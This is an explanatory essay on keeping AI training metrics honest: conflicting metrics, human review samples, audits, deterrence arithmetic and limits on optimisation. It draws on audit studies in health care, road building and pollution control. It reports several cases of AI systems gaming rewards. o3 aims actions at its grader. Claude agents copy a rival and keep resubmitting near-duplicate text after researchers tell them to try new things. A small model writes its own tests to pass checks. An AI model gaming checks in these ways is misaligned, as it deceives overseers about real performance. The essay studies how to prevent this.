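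Selection of this kind exploits the reviewers' weaknesses far less than training does. Choosing one version out of 20 conveys at most 4.3 bits of information about what reviewers like, whereas OpenAI counted about 900 bits in the comparisons that taught the backflip. So a company can use human verdicts to decide an occasional release, or to identify when the metrics need repair, without giving the system much chance to learn the reviewers' mistakes. This protection is much weaker if the versions come from training that already rewards something close to human approval, as in the study by Wen and colleagues.

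Changing the reviewers helps if the new ones make different mistakes. Replacing them with similar people probably achieves little, since most of the reviewers in that study became less accurate. It would be better to bring in someone with different expertise or to ask a different question, such as which qualification the summary leaves out instead of whether it is good. New reviewers need training, and their scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones unless both groups judge some of the same summaries. Experts may also disagree. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating language models' answers, even with a shared scoring guide.

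Giving reviewers more time is the most direct remedy for hurried mistakes. The correct answers in the question task came from groups of three to five people without time limits, and Wen and colleagues consider such judgements too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. Checking 200 summaries takes 10 hours of reviewers' time at three minutes each, but 600 hours if three people each spend an hour on every summary. A company could afford that for a small held-out sample, which would also show how often its quicker reviewers are wrong.

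AI assistance could make careful review cheaper, for example by criticising an answer or writing extra tests for a program. Wen and colleagues observe that researchers had mostly not tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant built on the same model as the system may miss the same faults, much as reward models with shared pretraining did. The company would have to pay for some unassisted expert checks to find out what the assistant misses.

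### Can people check the process instead?

Reviewers could also examine how a system reached its result, including its reasoning, actions and internal activity. These records aren't always informative. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two stages of the o3 run reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of attempts, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Wen and colleagues tried a probe of internal activity that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own trained model, the probe did little better than guessing.

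Long records are hard to judge even for someone who knows the task. In 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gave groups of four to six Claude agents research problems to work on for about 16 hours. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, and a leaderboard showed each one's score.

In one run, the agents had to teach a language model sets of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But a closer look at the logs showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates to try for a lucky result. As in Prolific's experiment, the agents could optimise for the score the team called "held-out".

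The gaming in that run was minor and did not spoil the overall result. A run with a less precise goal went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing a set position, and language models judged the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting the same text for another chance at a high score. The researchers told them to try new things, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but the agents always went back to resubmitting. The researchers suspect that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this.

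In the most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. With no more score to gain, they designed harder tests for themselves and produced a correct and useful result. A repeat of the run went much the same way. This suggests that removing a target can sometimes do more good than guarding it, although three case studies from one team are too few to tell us how often.

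The team's best way to follow a run was to copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it was trying to achieve. A judge model then rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researchers' intentions. This method exposed the near-duplicate submissions and revealed real work in a repeat of the blog-post run, which the researcher had written off entirely. It takes much less work than reading every log, but it depends on honest answers, and rewarding agents for good answers would make the answers a target too.

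## How would conflicting metrics and human sampling work together?

Conflicting metrics and human sampling address different failures. The metrics score every summary, so they can remove the reward for a shortcut that designers already know about. People can read only a few summaries, but they may notice a fault that nobody thought to measure. Thomas and Uminsky cite the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that designers can't foresee everything users will experience and so can't know in advance which metrics would capture it.

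Conflicting metrics and human sampling would each be a poor substitute for the other. With coverage as the only metric, a padded summary earns 3 points more than a careful one. If the only deterrent were reviewers reading 2 percent of the summaries, they would have to take more than 150 points from each padded summary they caught to make padding lower the expected score. The brevity score removes the advantage on every summary, because the padded one loses 7.5 points more than the careful one for its length. Reviewers are still needed to find false statements, which a word count can't reveal, and they have more time to look if a program has already penalized the padding.

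### One cycle for the summary system

The designers again pair coverage with length, but this time they treat length as a constraint. They reward coverage and give no reward to a summary of more than 200 words. A reward for brevity would encourage the system to keep dropping qualifications even after a summary was short enough.

Before training, the designers choose a measure to keep out of the reward. Experts with the report in front of them and no tight time limit will judge whether a summary would mislead a busy reader. The designers also write down a rule to stop if the share of misleading summaries is clearly higher than in the last version they accepted, so that they don't later excuse a bad sample because the coverage score is rising.

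They keep every summary along with its separate scores. Verma, whose search agent needed a gated reward, gives three reasons for keeping such records. A reward goes up when a system games it, so designers can't detect gaming from the number alone. The records can also explain a low score, for example by showing that an agent's wrong answers were guesses about obscure subjects. And they let designers ask new questions about a finished run without repeating it.

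After each round of training, the designers draw 200 summaries at random from the 10,000 that the current version has just written. Suppose they get these results:

| Version | Key points covered | Average length | Misleading summaries in the sample | Estimated share (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 240 words | 16 | 8% (±3.8) |
| After round 1 | 72% | 190 words | 12 | 6% (±3.3) |
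| After round 2 | 91% | 185 words | 30 | 15% (±4.9) |

The round 2 version scored best on the metrics, but the share of misleading summaries rose by 9 points, with a margin of about 6, so the designers stop and deploy the round 1 version. If they planned to check twenty rounds instead of two, chance would probably trigger the rule at some point, so they should confirm a bad result with a second sample before acting on it.

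According to the reviewers' notes, the system had left out a qualification in 21 of the 30 misleading summaries. The designers therefore add a score for the share of findings that keep the conditions the report attaches to them. This score conflicts with coverage because words used for conditions leave fewer of the 200 for other findings. The designers can test the score on the summaries the experts have already read, where it should separate the 21 from the sound ones. Passing that test proves little, though, because they designed the score with those summaries in mind.

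A cluster of faults doesn't always call for a new metric. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on an AI agent, describes an audit of 4,352 attempts at tasks. The audit counted an attempt as reward hacking only if a specific action manipulated the evaluation, and left cases with missing evidence for people to review. It confirmed four hacks, all in repeated attempts at the same task. That pattern suggests a flaw in the task, which designers can fix without changing the reward.

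The designers then retrain the summary system from its original version, because in experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, systems that continued from a flawed version often kept its faults. They draw a fresh sample, using reports that were not used to design the new score. Suppose coverage is now 80 percent and 10 of the 200 summaries are misleading, or 5 percent with a margin of error of 3 points. None of the ten omits a qualification, but six give a footnote the same weight as the main finding, so the next metric could measure emphasis. Eventually the remaining faults may be too varied to justify another metric, and the company might do better to have an editor check the most important summaries.

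### How can designers make the metrics harder to game?

Manheim proposes a six-step process for designing metrics, intended mainly for organisations. Designers first work out how the system produces its results and whom the metrics will affect. They settle the goals, then decide which qualities matter most in a metric, such as low cost, quick feedback, fairness or resistance to manipulation. Next they list possible measures and what each would miss. They plan how to use the measures, where human judgement should supplement them, and how people might game them. Finally, they set a date for reviewing the metrics and decide which events should prompt an earlier review.

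Pre-gaming is Manheim's term for looking for ways to game a proposed metric. One method is to imagine that the metric has already failed and explain how. AI developers can partly automate this search. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes using agents to look for hacks in the training environments before training began. Manheim warns against responding to every possible trick by prescribing how people must work. A school that counts teachers' classroom hours may discourage lesson planning, but if it also requires set hours of planning, teachers can no longer choose the activities that would help their pupils most.

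Several of Manheim's strategies work differently on a system in training than on people:

| Strategy | Why it makes gaming harder | Main drawbacks for people | Use in training an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People can't aim at a metric they don't know | People work the metric out from the rewards | Protects only measures outside the reward |
| Random weights | Gaming any one measure pays less reliably | The reward seems unfair and fits the goal less well | Little, if the weights vary independently of the outputs |
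| Diversification | A trick has to satisfy more measures | People may not know what to focus on | Useful if the measures have different weaknesses |
| Choosing the metric afterwards | Nobody knows which measure will count | Feedback comes late, and evaluators may play favourites | Useful for choosing between finished versions |
| Human judgement | People notice what the numbers miss | It takes time, and people can flatter their judges | Useful, but training can exploit the judges' mistakes |

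Keeping a metric secret doesn't work when it is part of the reward, because the optimiser receives the score thousands of times and shifts towards whatever raises it, even without a description of the metric. Manheim similarly argues that it is hard to keep a metric secret from people who get repeated feedback. He recommends using a secret metric once and then replacing it, as schools do with exam questions. The experts' verdicts in the summary cycle stay useful for the same reason, as long as the designers keep drawing new samples.

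Random weights fail because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. If the weights w₁ and w₂ vary at random, the average reward for an output with scores M₁ and M₂ is

E[w₁]M₁ + E[w₂]M₂,

where E[w] is the average weight. This is the same weighted sum as before, with some noise added. An employee may avoid gaming a measure because the payoff is uncertain, but a system trained on the average has no such reason. Choosing at random which outputs to check is different, because it stops a system from being careful only with the outputs that people will read.

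Choosing a metric afterwards gives evaluators a lot of discretion, which Manheim suggests limiting. They could fix the list of measures in advance and later only drop some or change their weights, or they could leave the choice to an outsider or a lottery. For instance, the company could prepare four expert tests and draw lots after training to pick the one that determines the release.

Manheim also recommends sometimes measuring without attaching any reward. Such measurements can show that something needs investigating, even if they don't show what is wrong. Similarly, a strange noise from a car engine rarely identifies the fault, but it gives the driver a reason to look for one.

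### What happened when organisations checked the work behind the numbers?

England's health service had many metrics but no systematic checks. From 2001, the government gave each health care organisation a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported results with other evidence.

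The reported improvements were large. By March 2003, almost no patients in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of those on waiting lists in Scotland and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, neither of which used star ratings. In 2004–05, official figures showed hospitals seeing 96 percent of emergency patients within the four-hour target, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey reported waits that short. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so some of the improvement was probably real.

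Hospitals and ambulance services also met targets in ways that didn't help patients. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours. A third of ambulance services "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years. A metric for follow-up delays would have conflicted with the target for new patients, because both groups needed the same appointments.

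Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations in 2002 and found reporting errors in 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists in three. Such checks were occasional, and much of the data came from the organisations the government was rating. Bevan and Hood therefore couldn't determine how much of the improvement was genuine.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured the effect of more auditing in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. The government normally audited about 4 percent of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials were told before construction that auditors would certainly inspect their project and read the results aloud at a village meeting.

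Olken needed a measure of corruption that officials had not prepared for. After construction, engineers dug holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. Nobody had told the villagers to expect this. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the officials said they had spent. In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent where an audit was certain. Other analyses of the data found reductions of between 5 and 9 percentage points.

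The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made. Missing spending fell about as much in villages the auditors hadn't yet visited when the engineers took their measurements as in villages they had.

Officials may also have shifted to a form of corruption that the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken considers this suggestive but not conclusive, because an official who feared an audit might also have hired relatives for their reliability. If it was favouritism, blocking one shortcut made an unmeasured one more attractive, as with the compressed summaries.

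Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on total missing spending. The invitations reduced missing wages, perhaps because workers wanted their own pay, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. A company that relies on users' complaints may have a similar problem, because users tend to report faults that inconvenience them.

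The Indonesian audits were certain to happen, so the experiment did not test random sampling. An experiment in Gujarat, India, did include it. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and could choose auditors who reported what the factories wanted. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

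The research team randomly assigned auditors to these plants, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group, with most of the reduction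 at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of this came from the repeated readings, because all the changes were introduced together. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Repeated readings would be a weak incentive if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get work. The company running the summary system faces the same risk if the team that trains the system also chooses the reviewers. The company could assign reviewers independently, pay them the same whatever their verdict, and have other experts repeat some of their checks.

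### When does a check discourage a shortcut?

For someone who weighs up the consequences, a shortcut stops paying when

c × d × L > g.

Here c is the chance of a check, d is the chance that the check reveals the shortcut, L is what the person loses if caught, and g is what they gain from the shortcut. In the Indonesian villages c was 1, but almost a fifth of the money still went missing, probably because d and L were low. Auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of villages, but it was mostly faulty paperwork that didn't prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. Where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose, Olken estimates that only about 6 percent went missing.

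In the original reward for the summary system, a compressed summary earns 8.8 points and a careful one 5.5, so g is 3.3. If reviewers read 5 percent of summaries and recognise four in five of the compressed ones they read, the penalty must be more than 3.3/(0.05 × 0.8), or about 83 points. If the metrics reduced the gain, the required penalty would fall by the same proportion, which is a practical reason to combine the two methods.

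The condition applies to a system in training only if the results of the checks reach its training. Village officials could read a letter about an audit and change their plans before anyone visited, but an optimiser changes its behaviour only in response to the rewards it receives. A sample that the company holds back entirely therefore doesn't discourage anything. A system can learn to anticipate checks, as the later o3 model did when it behaved according to what it believed its grader wanted, but it learned this from earlier rewards. Because verdicts that reach training become a target, the company needs one sample to feed penalties into training and a separate held-out sample to measure how common the faults are.

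Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested how to use a limited number of checks during training. As in the MATS experiment, a small language model could pass a cheap check by supplying its own test code. It wrote 16 answers to each programming problem, and the problem's full set of tests could expose the cheating. The experiment started from a version that was cheating in about 24 percent of its answers. In each of the arrangements below, the stronger check covered up to about a third of the answers that had passed the cheap one, and a caught cheat received the same penalty:

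| How the stronger check chose answers | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 training steps |
|---|---|
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| All passing answers to randomly chosen problems | 36–52% |
| All passing answers to the problems with the fewest passes | Near zero |

The deterrence condition helps explain why random checks failed. A passing answer earned 3.5 points, a failing one 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. An undetected cheat gained 3 points over a failing answer, and getting caught lowered the score by 6. With a third of the passing answers checked and every checked cheat recognised, the expected loss was 2 points, less than the gain. The targeted method made a check almost certain on the problems with the fewest passes, which raised the expected loss there to about 6.

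The targeted method also focused checks where cheating most influenced training. Training compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If only one of 16 answers passes, training reinforces it with a strength of 3.75, compared with 0.97 for each passing answer when eight pass and 0.25 when 15 pass. A successful cheat on a hard problem therefore affects the model far more than one on an easy problem. As cheating declined, there were fewer passing answers to check, and the targeted method used about half as many checks as random checking did.

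The size of the penalty mattered too. When a caught cheat earned 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, even a guaranteed check only cancelled the gain from cheating. At that penalty, targeted checks worked no better than random ones.

Designers could keep random checks and make the penalty larger. Li and colleagues tried this in a second environment, where a caught cheat received −5.94 instead of −0.8. Cheating fell, but the models ended 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with targeted checks. They attribute much of the difference to randomness, since a rare, very large penalty makes each training update erratic. The 83-point penalty in the summary example could cause the same problem, especially if reviewers sometimes mistakenly flag a careful summary.

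### Has anyone tested the combination?

No published experiment seems to compare conflicting metrics, human sampling and the two together in the same AI system. The study by Li and colleagues comes closest, but its stronger check was automatic and assumed to be reliable, and its weaker metrics did not conflict. The study supports concentrating checks where cheating has the most influence, but it can't show whether human reviewers would do as well as the automatic check, or whether conflicting metrics would leave them less cheating to catch.

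Some developers already combine easily computed rewards with audits. During training for *MiMo-V2.6*, developers regularly examined records of their agents' behaviour, used what they found to fix weaknesses in the environments, and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts, though this figure leaves out any hacks the audits missed. There was no comparison run without audits, so it is unclear how much they helped.

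A direct test would be to train four versions of one system: with a single metric, with conflicting metrics, with a single metric plus human sampling, and with conflicting metrics plus human sampling. Experts who had no part in the training would judge all four. Each version would need the same budget, since the hours people spend on sampling could otherwise go into designing better metrics. The combination might do worse than its parts suggest, because conflicting metrics remove the crude shortcuts that reviewers spot easily, and the remaining faults may be harder to recognise.

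### Would it be better to optimise less?

The main alternative is to keep the imperfect metric and limit how hard it is optimised. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) works out when to stop optimising. It treats the proxy and the true reward as two directions and assumes that designers know the largest possible angle between them, θ.

At first the optimiser can move straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90 degrees. Eventually it runs into a limit on what is possible and has to turn aside. If its new direction is at an angle φ to the proxy, it could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward. Once that total is more than 90 degrees, further training may reduce the true reward. The same condition in terms of speed is

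cos φ < sin θ,

where cos φ is how fast the proxy score rises for a given change in behaviour, as a fraction of its fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, designers should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate. If θ is 10 degrees, they can continue until it falls to 17 percent.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented all of these falls. But it stops optimization as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, which is often too early. This lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The guarantee no longer holds if θ is underestimated. The calculation also requires knowing how often the system takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of resources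 to estimate for a large system.

Early stopping and human sampling can support each other. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements. They also describe a procedure that trains until the proxy might become misleading, uses the resource-intensive true evaluation to improve the proxy, and then resumes training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if these evaluations eventually remove all the error. The summary designers' rule is cruder because it stops training only after people have found more misleading summaries, but it doesn't require an estimate of θ.

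Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty for moving away from a trusted starting model, usually measured by the KL divergence. This worked well with a cautious ensemble in the experiments by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, but it can fail when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one summary in a million from the starting model contains a string of characters that makes the scorer return 10,000 points. If the system learns to write such a summary 1 percent of the time, its average reward rises by 100 points. The KL divergence is only

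0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08.

Even a penalty of 10 points per unit of divergence would take away less than one point. The other 99 percent of summaries are unchanged, so the system gets an enormous reward without improving.

The KL divergence rises only with the logarithm of how rare an output was. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the size of the available errors grows faster than that logarithm, so an optimiser can always find an error large enough to outweigh the penalty. It can't do this when errors follow a bell curve. An error of six standard deviations then occurs about once in a billion outputs, and producing such errors 1 percent of the time adds only 0.06 standard deviations to the average score, while the divergence rises to 0.15. Designers can also cap the score. If no summary can earn more than 10 points, producing the faulty string 1 percent of the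 time adds at most 0.1 points to the average, and the penalty outweighs it.

Another way to limit optimisation is to choose at random from the better outputs instead of always taking the best. Taylor proposed a method of this kind, called quantilisation, in 2016. Thomas and Uminsky note that it sacrifices some performance and depends on a safe starting distribution. If the system picks at random from the top tenth of the starting model's summaries, no summary becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that model. The string that fools the scorer would appear at most once in 100,000 summaries, however high it scored.

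This limit does little to prevent common faults. If 8 percent of the starting model's summaries are misleading, the limit allows a tenfold rise to 80 percent, so the designers still need metrics and reviewers to reduce that share. The limit helps more with the rare, severe faults that a random sample usually misses. If the starting model misstates a drug's dose in one summary in 10,000, optimisation could raise that to one in 1,000 at most, even if nobody found the fault.
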